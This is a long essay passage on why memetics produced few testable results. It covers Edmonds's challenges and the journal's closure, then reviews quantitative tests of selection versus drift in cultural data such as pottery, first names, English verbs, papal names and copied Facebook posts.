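The claim that set memetics apart from its rivals was even harder to test. In *Memetics does provide a useful way*, Blackmore describes language, music and technology as parasites that often became useful to us, and says they evolved for their own sake, not for the benefit of people or their genes. On this view a meme may help its host, harm it or make no difference, so almost any finding about the hosts is compatible with the theory.

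Chvaja traces the shortage of tests to this separation between a meme's fitness and its host's. If customs spread whether or not they help people, they should also spread regardless of climate, food supply or disease. Chvaja cites Stefan Linquist's argument that this makes memetic explanations resemble null hypotheses, the assumptions of "no relationship" that researchers try to reject. If some villages forbid eating a certain fish, someone who thinks the taboo protects people can predict that it will be most common where the fish is poisonous. The memeticist predicts no pattern, but a small or careless survey could also find none, even if one existed.

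Researchers who expected culture to help its carriers could make more specific predictions. Chvaja gives the example of milk. Most people lose the ability to digest milk sugar at around age five. If herding made that ability useful, the gene that preserves it should be most common where people adopted cattle farming earliest, and Chvaja reports that it is.

Blackmore's argument that competition among memes favored genes for imitation, and so enlarged the human brain, has no such definite implications. In a 2024 encyclopedia article, Blackmore describes the larger brain as a burden on its owners. Chvaja objects that it isn't clear in which environments memes should affect genes this way, or how anyone could test the argument.

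The brain scans that Blackmore proposed as a test would not separate her theory from its rivals, because Boyd and Richerson also think that social learning helped to shape the brain. The two sides disagree about whether the brain grew larger than was useful to the people who had it. Settling that would require estimating how much food people living hundreds of thousands of years ago would have saved with slightly smaller brains, and how many skills they would have lost.

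Blackmore finds better evidence in experiments on children and apes. A demonstrator opens a box containing a reward, using some actions that help and some that do nothing. When the box is opaque, children and chimpanzees copy all the actions. When it is transparent, chimpanzees leave out the useless ones, but children still copy them. In another study, none of 46 bonobos copied the useless actions, though children readily did. Blackmore argues that this habit is hard to explain by any benefit to the child but is just what memes would need to evolve.

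She herself mentions that copying may help a child bond with the demonstrator. Copying every step is also useful because people often can't tell which ones matter. Burke would have fared better in the Australian interior if he had seen the Yantruwanta's whole method for making nardoo bread and copied every step, including those that looked pointless.

Blackmore and Stewart-Williams both point to a more direct test, a study of European witch hunts by Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry. Courts executed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people for witchcraft. Hofhuis and Boudry asked who gained from the largest hunts in the German city of Trier. The trials were slow and expensive, tore whole communities apart, and made the persecutors no money. Hofhuis and Boudry concluded that beliefs about pacts with the Devil and flights to witches' gatherings benefited nobody and survived because they spread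 well.

A reader of Stewart-Williams's essay asked what observation could disprove this claim. One answer is that court records might have shown the persecutors growing rich, in which case the ordinary explanation, that the hunts benefited them, would have been the better one. But beliefs can also persist by mistake or through fear, so the lack of a beneficiary does not show that selection shaped them. To show that, researchers would have to compare versions of the belief. For example, the idea that witches meet in groups gives a court a reason to demand more names, so hunts should have lasted longer where people held it.

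### Disgust in urban legends

The best test of what makes an idea fit came from outside the circle of memeticists. *Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001) studied urban legends, stories that people tell as true, such as the story that McDonald's put earthworms in its hamburgers. It proposed that legends spread partly because they arouse an emotion that most people share.

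Heath and colleagues chose disgust because psychologists had already listed what causes it. The list had seven items, including contact with rats or insects, eating something unsuitable, and cuts to the body. They could therefore judge how disgusting a legend was without knowing how popular it was.

In their first study, 63 students at Duke University read legends from websites and books. Of the 112 legends, 76 contained at least one item from the list. Each student rated 16 legends on seven-point scales for the emotions they aroused, their plausibility, their storytelling quality and the student's willingness to pass them on. At least eight students rated each legend. Heath and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each quality while holding the others constant.

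| Quality of the legend | Effect on willingness to pass it on |
|---|---|
| Interest | 0.49 |
| Plausibility | 0.34 |
| Characters who seem real | 0.30 |
| Disgust | 0.27 |
| Surprise | 0.24 |
| Rich plot | −0.24 |

A legend that was one standard deviation more disgusting scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on willingness to pass it on. A standard deviation measures how much the legends typically differ. Disgust had no clear effect in an analysis of the emotions alone, but an effect appeared when Heath and colleagues allowed for plausibility and other information in the story, perhaps because the more disgusting legends were harder to believe.

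Some other quality that goes with disgust might have produced this result, so in the second study they changed the legends themselves. They picked 12 at random from the 76 and prepared three versions of each. In one legend, a man opens a soda that has a dead rat in it. In the mildest version he notices the smell and does not drink, in the middle one he drinks it, and in the worst he swallows pieces of the rat. Another 42 students each read all 12 legends at one level of disgust.

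The most disgusting versions scored 0.71 points higher than the mildest on the seven-point scale, while the middle versions scored only 0.07 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The most disgusting version outscored the mildest for 10 of the 12 legends, although students found the most disgusting versions less plausible. Heath and colleagues also found it hard to make about half of the original legends any more disgusting, as one would expect if earlier tellers had favored the disgusting versions.

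Students may not do what they say they would do, so the third study measured actual spread. Heath and colleagues counted how many of ten urban-legend websites carried each of the 76 legends. Without knowing the results, they also noted which of the seven items each legend contained. The legends contained 2.63 items on average. Each additional item raised the chance that one more site would carry the legend by about 20%, and plausibility made no significant difference.

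The websites are a rough measure of what people tell one another. The sites may have copied legends from each other, and Heath and colleagues had used the same ten sites to find legends. Since every legend in the sample was at least somewhat disgusting, the study can't show whether disgusting legends spread better than ones that aren't. Heath later told Stanford Magazine in *Legendary Subjects* that legends are "selected not because they're true, but because they punch emotional buttons". The first study doesn't support such a sharp contrast between truth and emotion, because plausibility mattered slightly more than disgust.

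Heath and colleagues measured how willing people are to pass a legend on, but not how much it changes when they do. In a later experiment by Stubbersfield, 120 people in chains of three read legends and recalled them for the next person. They recalled highly emotional legends more accurately than less emotional ones, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Emotion can therefore affect both the selection term and the transmission term of the Price equation.

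The article appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, not in the *Journal of Memetics*. Heath and colleagues used "meme" as a general word for ideas that spread, and their hypothesis was about human emotions. In Boyd and Richerson's terms, they had found a content bias. Their explanation doesn't require legends to have interests of their own, so Kronfeldner would call it ordinary, but its predictions could have failed.

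### Edmonds's three challenges

The psychologist Andrew Whiten (2001) reviewed Aunger's *Darwinizing Culture* in *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results*. He called most writing on memes abstract, theoretical or highly speculative, and gave memetics five to ten years to produce real results.

In *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics*, a letter in the journal he had launched, Edmonds (2002) warned that memetics would become a footnote in the history of science unless it met those challenges. He described himself as agnostic about memes and repeated advice Hull had given at a conference: "Stop talking about Memetics and start doing it."

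His first challenge was to produce one conclusive case study of a cultural process that evolves in a narrow, Darwinian sense. He set four minimum requirements.

- A physical mechanism, outside the mind, must copy particular patterns many times, with few errors but some variation.
- The lineages must stay unbroken for long enough to let the patterns adapt to outside conditions. If many people copy an idea from one book and hardly anyone copies it from them, the idea can't evolve.
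- Over a long period, success must correlate with identifiable advantages that a meme has over comparable memes. A vaguely plausible reason is not enough.
- The numbers must agree with population genetics, for example with Price's theorem.

The last requirement is a real test only if a researcher estimates the rates in one period and uses them to predict the next, because any set of counts will fit the Price equation. Suppose lawyers have used two versions of a clause, A and B, in 500 contracts each. The researcher finds that each contract with A serves as the model for 1.2 new contracts on average and each contract with B for 1.0, and that lawyers change A to B in 1% of the copies. A's share of the new contracts is then 54%. If the rates stay the same, its share of the next batch should be about 58%. A very different figure would mean that the rates had changed, perhaps because a court had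 ruled against A.

Edmonds's own suggestions included legal phrases and nursery rhymes. When a phrase has succeeded in court, lawyers copy it word for word because a change might invite a new interpretation, and dated documents would help researchers trace the lineages. Children learn nursery rhymes by heart, rhyme and meter help keep the wording stable, and printed versions go back hundreds of years. But a memorized rhyme is in the mind, where Edmonds did not want the copying mechanism to be.

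Neither of the two most relevant studies from those years met all four requirements.

| Requirement | Word sets on Usenet (1997) | Disgust in urban legends (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical copying mechanism | Only for quoted text | None identified |
| Long, unbroken lineages | Replies recorded, but over a short period | Not traced |
| Success tied to an identifiable advantage | Word set chosen because it fitted | Yes, but not followed over time |
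| Numbers that agree with population genetics | Not tested | Not tested |

A study of legal phrases might meet all these criteria and still not support the memeticists' main claim. Lawyers repeat a phrase because it wins cases, so its spread benefits them and their clients. Edmonds's second challenge was therefore to produce a theory of when it helps to treat a pattern as evolving for its own benefit.

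He gave the fact that the number 192 bus goes from Stockport to central Manchester as an example of when it does not help. One person may tell another, but people who need to be sure check the timetable, so the chains of transmission are short. The information spreads because it is true and useful. With nursery rhymes, almost any rhythmic words might send a child to sleep, so a particular rhyme's success may depend more on how easy it is to remember than on what it does for parents.

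Edmonds wanted a theory that would predict which cases are like the bus and which are like the rhyme. It had to use information researchers could obtain, which excluded the contents of people's minds, and it had to hold up against observation. He imagined comparing what a meme contributes to its own fitness with what it contributes to the fitness of its hosts, but he had no way to do it.

Edmonds was skeptical of Blackmore's larger claims. He argued that the brain's biological demands are too great for it to have evolved merely for the sake of memes, and that people who hosted memes must generally have gained from them. Blackmore has a possible answer, because genes for imitation can spread if good imitators do better than poor ones, even if the population as a whole gains nothing, as in Rogers's thought experiment about copying. But this answer depends on how much imitators gained and how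 much they lost by having a larger brain, and Blackmore had no figures for either.

The third challenge was to build a computer simulation in which memetic evolution emerges without being programmed in. The simulated individuals had to behave in ways outsiders would find believable, and imitation had to arise from their interactions and then gain its own momentum. Edmonds compared this to simulating the origin of life from chemicals. A successful simulation would have shown only that such a process is possible, so it would have mattered less than the case study.

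### The end of the journal

The *Journal of Memetics* closed three years later. *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015), a post on the blog New Savanna, dates the journal's last issue to 2005. Chvaja also gives 2005, but writes that the journal was discontinued in 2004. Both dates can be right if the editors decided to stop in 2004 and published a final issue the next year. Blackmore (2005) wrote in *Why is there still no science of memes?*, the summary of a lecture she gave that March, that the journal "seems to have failed".

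Chvaja counts 41 original studies and four commemorative ones in the journal, or about five a year, which is very few for the main journal of a field. Chvaja quotes Edmonds's explanation that the journal closed for lack of good submissions, and cites Edmonds for the finding that only 41 articles in the Web of Science, a large index of journals, used the word "memetics" between 1986 and 2004. The two counts of 41 may match by coincidence or because of a slip.

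The AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2022) remembers hearing the editor announce at a meeting that the field was a failure and that he was closing the journal. She then went to another symposium and heard three excellent papers on memetics, including her own, presented as cultural evolution. Her memory of the details is shaky, since she calls the editor Bruce Blumberg and dates the meeting only to between 2005 and 2008.

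Edmonds gave his verdict on memetics in the journal's last issue, in an article called *The revealed poverty of the gene-meme analogy*. According to New Savanna, he distinguished a broad approach, which models social life with evolutionary methods, from a narrow one, which relies on a close analogy between genes and memes. The narrow approach had failed, but the broad one continued in other journals, usually without the word "meme".

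He gave two reasons. Memeticists often just redescribed things, and describing a religion as a set of memes does not show that it behaves like one. They were also too ambitious, trying to explain religion or consciousness before they had evidence or detailed causal models of anything simpler.

Edmonds also published a graph of how many papers in Google Scholar mentioned memetics each year. The number peaked in 2001 and then fell steeply, and he suggested that memetics had been "a short-lived fad". Tyler repeated the searches in November 2008 and found that the number had risen every year from 1990 to 2006. He attributed the difference to Google Scholar's delay in indexing new papers, which makes the counts for the most recent years too low.

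Tyler's criticism of the graph is convincing, but he goes too far when he calls the graph the article's only empirical evidence, since Chvaja takes the Web of Science count from the same article. An increase in papers that mention memetics doesn't mean an increase in tests, because critics mention it too. Tyler later conceded that memetics had never taken off as an academic science.

### Explanations of the failure

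The simplest explanation is that the idea was wrong. Tyler quotes a 2009 lecture in which the psychologist Steven Pinker said that neural networks, cognitive neuroscience and evolutionary psychology had all flourished since 1976, with their own conferences, journals and textbooks, while memetics had not. Pinker thought the idea was deeply flawed because natural selection explains design without a designer, whereas human brains design culture. Tyler replies that engineers designed both the VHS and Betamax video formats, and buyers still selected one of them.

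*Darwinian Creativity and Memetics*, a review of Kronfeldner's book, calls the gene-centered view mistaken even in biology. Such a mistake can hardly explain why memetics stalled, because the same view led to a great deal of biological research. Wrong ideas usually fail because their predictions turn out to be false, but memeticists made few predictions precise enough to be proved false, and an error in the idea does not explain why.

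Chvaja attributes the shortage of tests to memeticists' adopting two beliefs from Williams and Dawkins, that evolution by selection needs discrete units and that a meme's fitness is separate from its host's. The first belief led them to spend years trying to define a meme, and the second made their predictions hard to connect with measurable conditions. Boyd, Richerson and their successors began with models of when learning from others is beneficial, and did not have to defend either belief.

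In her 2024 article, Blackmore replies that it was mostly the critics who worried about units, while memeticists were content to treat memes as information that people copy. This is true of her and Dennett, but Delius, Lynch, Benzon, Gatherer and Aunger all proposed their own answers to what the unit was. She does not dispute the second half of Chvaja's argument, and still says that the main difference between memetics and its rivals is that memes evolve for their own benefit.

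Chvaja's comparison covers only two programs, though, and they also differed in their mathematics and in how they trained students. Chvaja describes memeticists as lonely thinkers whose students rarely continued their work, while Boyd and Richerson's ideas passed to Henrich and then to a third generation. Not all memeticists separated the two kinds of fitness, either. In 2001 the *Journal of Memetics* published a paper by John Gottsch that explained religious beliefs by how they helped believers reproduce.

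Burman gives more weight to popularization, beginning with Hofstadter and Dennett's anthology. Chvaja reports that Burman also linked the idea's rapid spread in the 1980s and 1990s to the rise of individualistic ideologies in the United States and Britain. Memeticists then reached the public through popular books that were not peer-reviewed, and Fog says other scientists ignored them for that reason.

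Popularity alone does not prevent research. *The Selfish Gene* was also popular, but the theory in its earlier chapters already had a research field, while readers excited by the last chapter, on memes, had no such field to join.

Blackmore has blamed the reception of memetics. In her 2005 lecture she considered that memetics might simply be wrong, but also that people might be too frightened by its implications to take it seriously. There was some hostility. Whiten found that one of the anthropologists in *Darwinizing Culture* sneered at memes, but thought that another, Maurice Bloch, had criticized them fairly. Fog adds that researchers in the natural sciences and cultural studies had long distrusted each other, and that memetics fell between the two fields. But in 2001 a major psychology journal published an article by Heath and colleagues with "memes" in the title, so a paper with data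 could be published despite the hostility.

Memetics may also have needed more time, but Whiten's ten years ended in 2011, and attempts to revive memetics since the journal closed have produced little evidence for its central claim. In Neuroanthropology's *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008), a critic mentioned an effort to restart the journal and hoped it would fail. In 2020 Chvaja could name only two well-known scholars still active as memeticists, Blackmore and Dennett, and Dennett died in 2024.

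Blackmore now sees a revival of memetics, and cites research on internet memes, online jokes, music and evolutionary economics. Much of this research concerns memes in the newer sense of pictures and jokes that people share online, which Bryson regards as closer to an art form than to what Dawkins meant. Studies of how such jokes spread can provide good data on copying without assuming that a joke has interests of its own.

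Interest also continues outside universities. DefenderOfBasic, in *News & History*, a page promoting "open memetics", counts a January 2026 course at Johns Hopkins University as the first memetics class of a new paradigm. The university describes the course as computational semiotics, the study of signs and meaning using computers, and does not mention memetics. Somkin (2026) published another concept paper, *Social Memes as Neurocultural Agents*, in February.

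The remaining explanation is that memetics continued under another name rather than failing. Stewart-Williams repeats a colleague's joke that the work of Boyd, Richerson, Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza is "stealth memetics". Kate Distin, who published *The Selfish Meme* in 2005, called her next book *Cultural Evolution* (2011) and kept the word "meme" out of its main text because she thought most readers would not accept it.

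The name "memetics" did put people off, but the rival program differed in more than name. It began before Dawkins coined the word "meme" and never adopted the claim that memes are the beneficiaries of cultural evolution. Stewart-Williams guesses that 95% of research on cultural evolution can do without that claim, and that memetics is needed for the other 5%, such as research on witch hunts, where a custom harms the people who keep it up. But Boyd and Richerson's models also allow harmful customs to spread, for example when people copy everything a prestigious person does.

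After a meeting of her discussion group, the MemeLab, in August 2019, Blackmore herself wondered whether memetics was the same as conventional cultural evolution theory. She wrote that she might as well give up on memetics if it was, and wanted to know which testable predictions would tell the two apart if it was not.

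## Measuring selection in cultural data, 1995 to 2026

To show that selection made an idea common, a researcher needs to know how common it could have become without selection. Memeticists seldom worked this out. Geneticists already had a method for this, and archaeologists and anthropologists began applying it to culture around 1990.

### The neutral model

The neutral model is a baseline in which nobody prefers one variant to another. It describes N people who each hold one variant, such as a way of decorating pots. In each round, N newcomers replace them. Each newcomer invents a new variant with probability μ, the innovation rate, and otherwise copies a random person from the previous round.

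Variants' shares change even without selection, because by chance some people attract several copiers and others attract none. Geneticists call this drift. If half of 1,000 people hold a variant and nobody invents a new one, its share typically moves by about 1.6 percentage points in one round of copying. After 100 rounds, it is typically about 15 points from where it started.

Inventions add variants and drift removes them, so the population settles at a predictable level of concentration. One measure of this is F, the chance that two people picked at random hold the same variant. Two people match only if neither of them invented something, which has probability (1 − μ)². They must also have copied either the same person, which has probability 1/N, or two different people who already matched. So

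F = (1 − μ)²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)F]

When μ is small and N is large, this gives approximately

F = 1/(1 + 2Nμ)

With N = 1,000 and μ = 0.001, people invent about one new variant per round and F is one third, the same as if three variants had equal shares. With ten times as many people, or ten times the innovation rate, F falls to about 5%. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) stress in *Random drift and culture change* that only the product of N and μ matters, so a small population that innovates often can look like a large one that rarely does.

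A few variants can therefore be far more common than the rest even if nobody prefers them. *Unbiased Cultural Transmission in Time-Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* (2012) explains that drift also occurs when people have preferences, because chance affects who copies whom in any finite population. Evidence of drift therefore doesn't show that people choose at random.

### Pots and baby names

Archaeologists took up the neutral model because Robert Dunnell had proposed in 1978 that style consists of the features of objects that selection does not affect. Neiman (1995), in *Stylistic Variation in Evolutionary Perspective*, worked out what this implies for prehistoric pottery from Illinois. He examined how diverse the decoration was within each collection and how much the collections differed. Under the model, potters who copy from other settlements bring in new decorations and keep the settlements'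 pottery similar. When settlements lose contact, their decoration becomes less diverse and differs more between them. Kandler and Shennan (2013) report that drift and innovation alone could account for the changes in the pots, and that this contradicted archaeologists' earlier conclusions about the region.

Hahn and Bentley (2003), in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, applied the model to American first names. They took the 1,000 most common names for each sex in each decade of the twentieth century, from a 5% sample of social security records. In every decade a few names were very common and many were rare, in nearly the same proportions, even though the population more than tripled and individual names came and went. Mildred ranked ninth among girls' names in the 1900s and had dropped off the list by the 1990s. Ashley ranked first in the 1990s but was not on the list before the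 1950s.

Hahn and Bentley then simulated a population in which each baby gets the name of a random earlier baby or, occasionally, a new name. With the best value of Nμ, the simulated distribution matched the real one almost perfectly (r² above 0.99). They concluded that random copying could explain the distribution without any preference or selection.

Bentley and colleagues tested the model harder with pottery from farming settlements of about 5300 to 4850 BC, which lay along 1.3 kilometers of the Merzbach, a stream in western Germany. The pots carry 35 types of motif. If potters copied only others in their own settlement, common motifs should stand out more in the smaller settlements, and the curve showing how the number of motifs falls as popularity rises should be flatter there. From the largest settlement's slope of 1.08, the model predicted a slope of 0.91 for the smallest, which had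 a fifth as many pots. The actual slope was also 1.08. Bentley and colleagues inferred that potters in the whole valley copied one another and formed a single population. That is plausible for settlements so close together, but they proposed it only after the first prediction had failed.

The larger problem is that processes other than drift can produce the same distributions. *You Name It* (Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues, 2012) followed names from year to year and found that they rise and fall in an almost wholly predictable way, rather like an infection, even though their distribution looks like the result of pure drift. According to *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, researchers had also fitted the neutral model to song charts, dog breeds and keywords in scientific papers before critics raised this objection.

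*Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) argues that rare variants are critical for distinguishing random copying from a taste for novelty. But a list of the 1,000 most common names leaves out the rare ones, and by 2000 about a quarter of American girls had names not on the list.

### Verbs that changed without a cause

Records of change over time allow a stronger test of selection. Linguists usually assume that when one form of a word replaces another, something must have favored the new form. In *Evolutionary forces in language change* (2016; published in *Nature* in 2017), Ahern, Newberry and colleagues asked whether drift could have caused the replacement instead.

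They used the Frequency Increment Test, which geneticists had developed for genes. If a form's share of all uses is v in one period and v′ in the next, and t is the time between them, the test calculates

Y = (v′ − v)/√(2v(1 − v)t)

This divides each change by a measure of how large a change drift tends to produce, which is greater over longer intervals and when the share is near one half. Under drift, Y should average zero, so the researcher checks whether its average is further from zero than chance would allow. This check does not require knowing N. The two records below are invented, with equal time between periods.

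| Share of the new form in six successive periods | Probability of so consistent a trend under drift alone (p-value) |
|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.38, 0.50, 0.58, 0.70 | Less than 0.001 |
| 0.20, 0.45, 0.30, 0.60, 0.50, 0.70 | About 0.3 |

Both forms rise from 20% to 70%, but only the steady rise is strong evidence of selection. Selection may also have caused the erratic rise, but drift could easily have produced it.

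Ahern and colleagues applied the test to 36 verbs with both a regular and an irregular past tense, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", using about 704,000 occurrences in American texts published between 1810 and 2009. They could reject drift for six verbs at the usual threshold of 0.05. Selection favored the irregular form in four of these (dove, woke, lit and snuck), although linguists had generally expected verbs to become regular. The other two were moving toward "weaved" and "smelled". With 36 tests at that threshold, drift alone would produce about two such results, so one or two of the six may well be mistakes.

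Rarer verbs seemed to drift more, as the neutral model predicts, because a smaller number of uses behaves like a smaller population. This offers a new explanation for why common words change less over time, which linguists had usually attributed to selection protecting them against new forms.

The same test gave mixed results for the auxiliary "do", as in "You did not ask" instead of "You asked not". Ahern and colleagues could reject drift in negative statements and commands (p-values of 0.01 and 0.02), but not in questions, where "do" spread first. They suggest that "do" became common in questions by chance, and that people then preferred it elsewhere for consistency. But the only evidence for chance in questions is that the test did not reject drift, which could also happen if the test was too weak to detect selection. For one type of question they had just 513 examples.

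The shift from "dived" to "dove" coincided with the invention of cars and a rise in the use of "drove", according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. Robin Clark, a linguist on the team, told the site that a group of irregular verbs that rhyme pulls other verbs with the same rhyme toward irregular forms. This explanation came after the result, as memeticists' explanations usually did, but a linguist could test it by predicting which other verbs will change when a rhyming verb becomes more common.

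### Grouping the data

Before running the test, a researcher has to group the texts into periods, because most verbs are too rare to give a reliable share for every year. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice of periods can change the result. In the invented example, averaging the erratic record in pairs gives shares of 0.325, 0.45 and 0.60, which look like a steady rise, and the p-value falls from 0.3 to about 0.04. Three periods are too few for a reliable test, but the same smoothing affects longer records.

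Ahern and colleagues had chosen periods that contained roughly equal numbers of uses, so the periods differed in length. For "light", the first ran from 1810 to 1863 and the last from 1994 to 2009. Karjus and colleagues reran the test with 13 different groupings. In most of them, the test flagged between three and seven verbs, which supported the finding that few verbs show selection, but the flagged verbs varied. The test flagged "sneak" in almost every grouping with periods of varying length, and in none with periods of fixed length. It flagged only four verbs (light, smell, sneak and wake) in most groupings.

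In their simulations of pure drift, the test wrongly reported selection in about 5% of cases, as expected with a threshold of 0.05, but grouping the simulated years into longer periods raised that rate. Grouping can also make the test miss what looks like strong selection. The regular form "burned" rose from 36% to 62% to 82% over three decades of the early nineteenth century, but the original grouping put those decades into one period.

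*Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) applied a newer method to English verbs and reports that it is more reliable than the earlier ones. According to the preprint, the p-value was below 0.05 for at least 18 verbs, including "burn" and "spill", for which Ahern and colleagues could not reject drift. In both cases selection favored the regular form. "Sneak" again showed strong selection toward "snuck" with the new method. The claim that most of these changes were due to chance therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2017.

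Missing data can do more damage than grouping. In 2019 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of beliefs in moralizing gods, who punish people for wronging others. Some researchers had argued that such beliefs help societies grow by helping strangers cooperate, which implies that the beliefs should come before the growth. Using a historical database that covered some 10,000 years, Whitehouse and colleagues found that moralizing gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people.

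Bret Beheim and colleagues then examined how the study had handled missing data. For 61% of the entries, most of them for smaller societies, the database had no information about whether people believed in moralizing gods. Whitehouse and colleagues had counted all of these as societies without such gods. But small early societies often left no writing, so historians would not know about their gods either way. When Beheim and colleagues used only the known entries, the order reversed and the gods came first. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. The retraction does not establish that the gods helped societies grow, because the surviving data are sparse where the two explanations differ.

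### Rare names and new breeds

First names are much better recorded than gods. Newberry and Plotkin (2021) followed names over time in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* and reached a different conclusion from Hahn and Bentley. They used yearly records to estimate the growth rate of names in each range of popularity. These rates would all be equal if people copied names at random, and highest for common names if people conformed.

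Newberry and Plotkin found the reverse in the names of 245 million Americans, starting in 1935. Names given to about one baby in 10,000 tended to grow by 1.4% a year, while names given to more than one in 100 tended to shrink by 1.6% a year. They rejected random copying (p < 0.0001). The pattern was similar in France, Norway and the Netherlands. In all four countries, names stopped growing at between 8 and 32 births in 10,000, although the largest population was nearly 70 times the smallest.

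The method also showed that a name's content matters. Biblical names grew faster than other names at every level of popularity, and made up nearly 40% of the most common names but only 2% of the rarest. So parents seem to avoid common names, but less so when the names are Biblical.

The interpretation of dog breed popularity had changed in the same way. Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004) argued in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* that drift explains breed popularity in the United States over 50 years, apart from large swings in a few breeds. Newberry and Plotkin analyzed more than 50 million American Kennel Club registrations from 1926 to 2005, covering 153 breeds. The rarest breeds grew by about 16% a year on average, and the most common slowly declined.

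But a preference for rarity can't explain why breeds boom and then crash, because a breed should grow at the same rate whenever it is equally rare, whether it is on its way up or down. Newberry and Plotkin therefore simulated buyers who prefer new breeds, whether or not they are rare. When each year's newest breeds had an advantage of about 1% over the previous year's, the simulation produced booms and crashes like the real ones, and the same relation between popularity and growth. Anyone who measured only that relation would have wrongly concluded that the simulated buyers cared about rarity.

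Social Security files also leave out where parents got each baby's name, so Newberry and Plotkin could measure how fast a name's use grew but not how parents copied it. Parents who avoid a name because three children on their street already have it produce the same figures as parents who have tired of it.

### Two thousand years of popes

*Quo nomine vis vocari?* (Lappo and Rosenberg, 2026) applied the neutral model to a much smaller record that covers a very long period, the names of 265 popes. The popes used 81 different names, the most common of them 21 times. In the model, a new pope copies the name of a random predecessor or picks an unused one. Lappo and Rosenberg tested whether the names were more unequal in popularity than the model predicts, which would suggest conformity, or more equal, which would suggest that popes preferred rare names.

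The test was repeated after each pope, starting with the 44th, the first point at which it could give more than one answer. In 83 of the 222 tests, the names fitted random copying. In the other 139, the name frequencies were too unequal for that, so popes seemed to have favored common names. The 222 results are not independent, because each test adds one pope to the same list. Early popes also used their birth names, so the names from that period show what Roman parents liked.

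A second analysis avoided part of this problem by taking 200 years at a time and treating earlier names as given. Most of these periods fitted random copying or conformity, except the eleventh to thirteenth centuries, when popes chose rare old names unusually often. Between 1046 and 1144, 13 of 17 popes were the second to use their name. Historians think these popes wanted to distance themselves from an earlier period dominated by Johns and Benedicts. The test identified a period that historians already thought unusual for other reasons, which gives some confidence in the method.

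But the neutral model does badly on new names. Fitted to the whole list, it gives a 13% chance that the pope elected in 2025 would choose a name no pope had used before. Yet none of the well over 100 popes between 914 and 1978 chose such a name. If each had a 13% chance of doing so, the probability of even 100 popes in a row choosing old names would be less than one in a million. The main test can't detect this, because it takes the number of different names as given. Lappo and Rosenberg also estimated the innovation rate separately for each 200-year period, and it was zero for most of the time between 914 and 1978. Random copying may describe which old names popes chose, but papal custom determined whether they could choose a new one.

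### Chains of people in the laboratory

Records of names don't show the source of each copy, but experiments can. In a transmission chain, one person reads a text and writes down what they remember, the next person reads that version, and so on. The experimenter can compare every copy with its source.

Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar, in *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission* (2006), used transmission chains to test an idea about the evolution of intelligence, that people are especially good at handling information about other people. They compared gossip, meaning information about intense relationships between other people, with information about one person's behavior or about the physical environment. They scored how many of the statements in the original text each person recalled (*Data and reanalysis in R for Mesoudi, Whiten & Dunbar (2006)*). People passed on more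 of the gossip, and did so more accurately. A second experiment that controlled for how coherent the stories were gave the same result.

In a chain like this, the experimenter hands each version to exactly one person, so every version leaves one copy. The selection term of the Price equation is therefore zero by design, and the experiment measures only the transmission term. It shows that gossip survives retelling better, but not that people choose to retell it more often. Heath and colleagues' study of urban legends measured selection but not transmission.

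Chains can also show where changes lead. In *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup*, an experiment from January 2026, people passed on how common various traits were in their own group and in another group. After ten steps, the figure for each group was close to either 50% or about 12%, giving four combinations. The starting figures strongly predicted which combination a chain would end near.

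In Henrich and Boyd's model of beliefs about the Moon, learners end up at the same attractor as the person they learned from, and something like that assumption seems to hold here. But the researchers looked for the four clusters only after collecting the data, and their method will divide any set of points into clusters. The clusters scored 0.6 out of a possible 1 on a measure of how well separated they were.

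### Copied posts on Facebook

The largest record of copying outside the laboratory comes from Facebook. Before the site had a "share" button, people spread a text by copying it from a friend's post and pasting it into their own, and many texts asked readers to do so. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014), Adamic, Lento and colleagues collected 4,087 such texts from 2009 to 2011, which together appeared in more than 460 million posts. They called each family of similar texts a meme and each distinct wording a variant.

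One post that Adamic and colleagues studied began, "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", and asked readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. People posted that exact wording more than 470,000 times. Others added words at the start or in the middle, or changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours". To trace descent, Adamic and colleagues linked each post to the most similar earlier post by one of the person's friends, and counted a mutation when the wordings differed. The mutation rate for this text was 11%. Descendants of the "24 hours" version mostly kept that phrase, so the changes were inherited. Posts tended to differ more from the original as the chain of copies grew longer.

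At that rate, a variant has to attract about 12% more copies than average to keep its share, because 1/0.89 is about 1.12. Dawkins had no such figure for ideas in 1976, and this one applies to text copied by computer, not to ideas that people put into their own words.

Adamic and colleagues compared the counts with the Yule process, a neutral model of a growing population in which every post is equally likely to be copied next. If the mutation rate μ is low, the model predicts that a fraction 1/(y(y + 1)) of the variants will have y copies. Half of the variants should appear once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times, while a very few should appear hundreds of thousands of times. The number of variants with y copies should therefore fall off roughly as 1/y², an exponent of 2. The counts for 121 of the 123 largest memes followed a curve of this kind, with an average exponent of 2.01.

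The model also predicts how unequal the variants' frequencies will be from the mutation rate alone. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all variants are equally common and close to 1 when one dominates, should be about (1 − μ)/(1 + μ) when μ is small, or 0.80 for a mutation rate of 11%. Across 876 memes that spread almost entirely between friends, the correlation between mutation rate and Gini coefficient was −0.97. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) objects that the theory covers only very low and very high mutation rates, but Adamic and colleagues also simulated the rates in between.

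The model fails for texts that ask people to change them. One asked readers to add their place of birth, so almost every copy was a mutation. But many people were born in the same large cities and independently produced the same text. Dennett had worried about this problem of independent invention, and Adamic and colleagues could detect it because the model no longer fitted.

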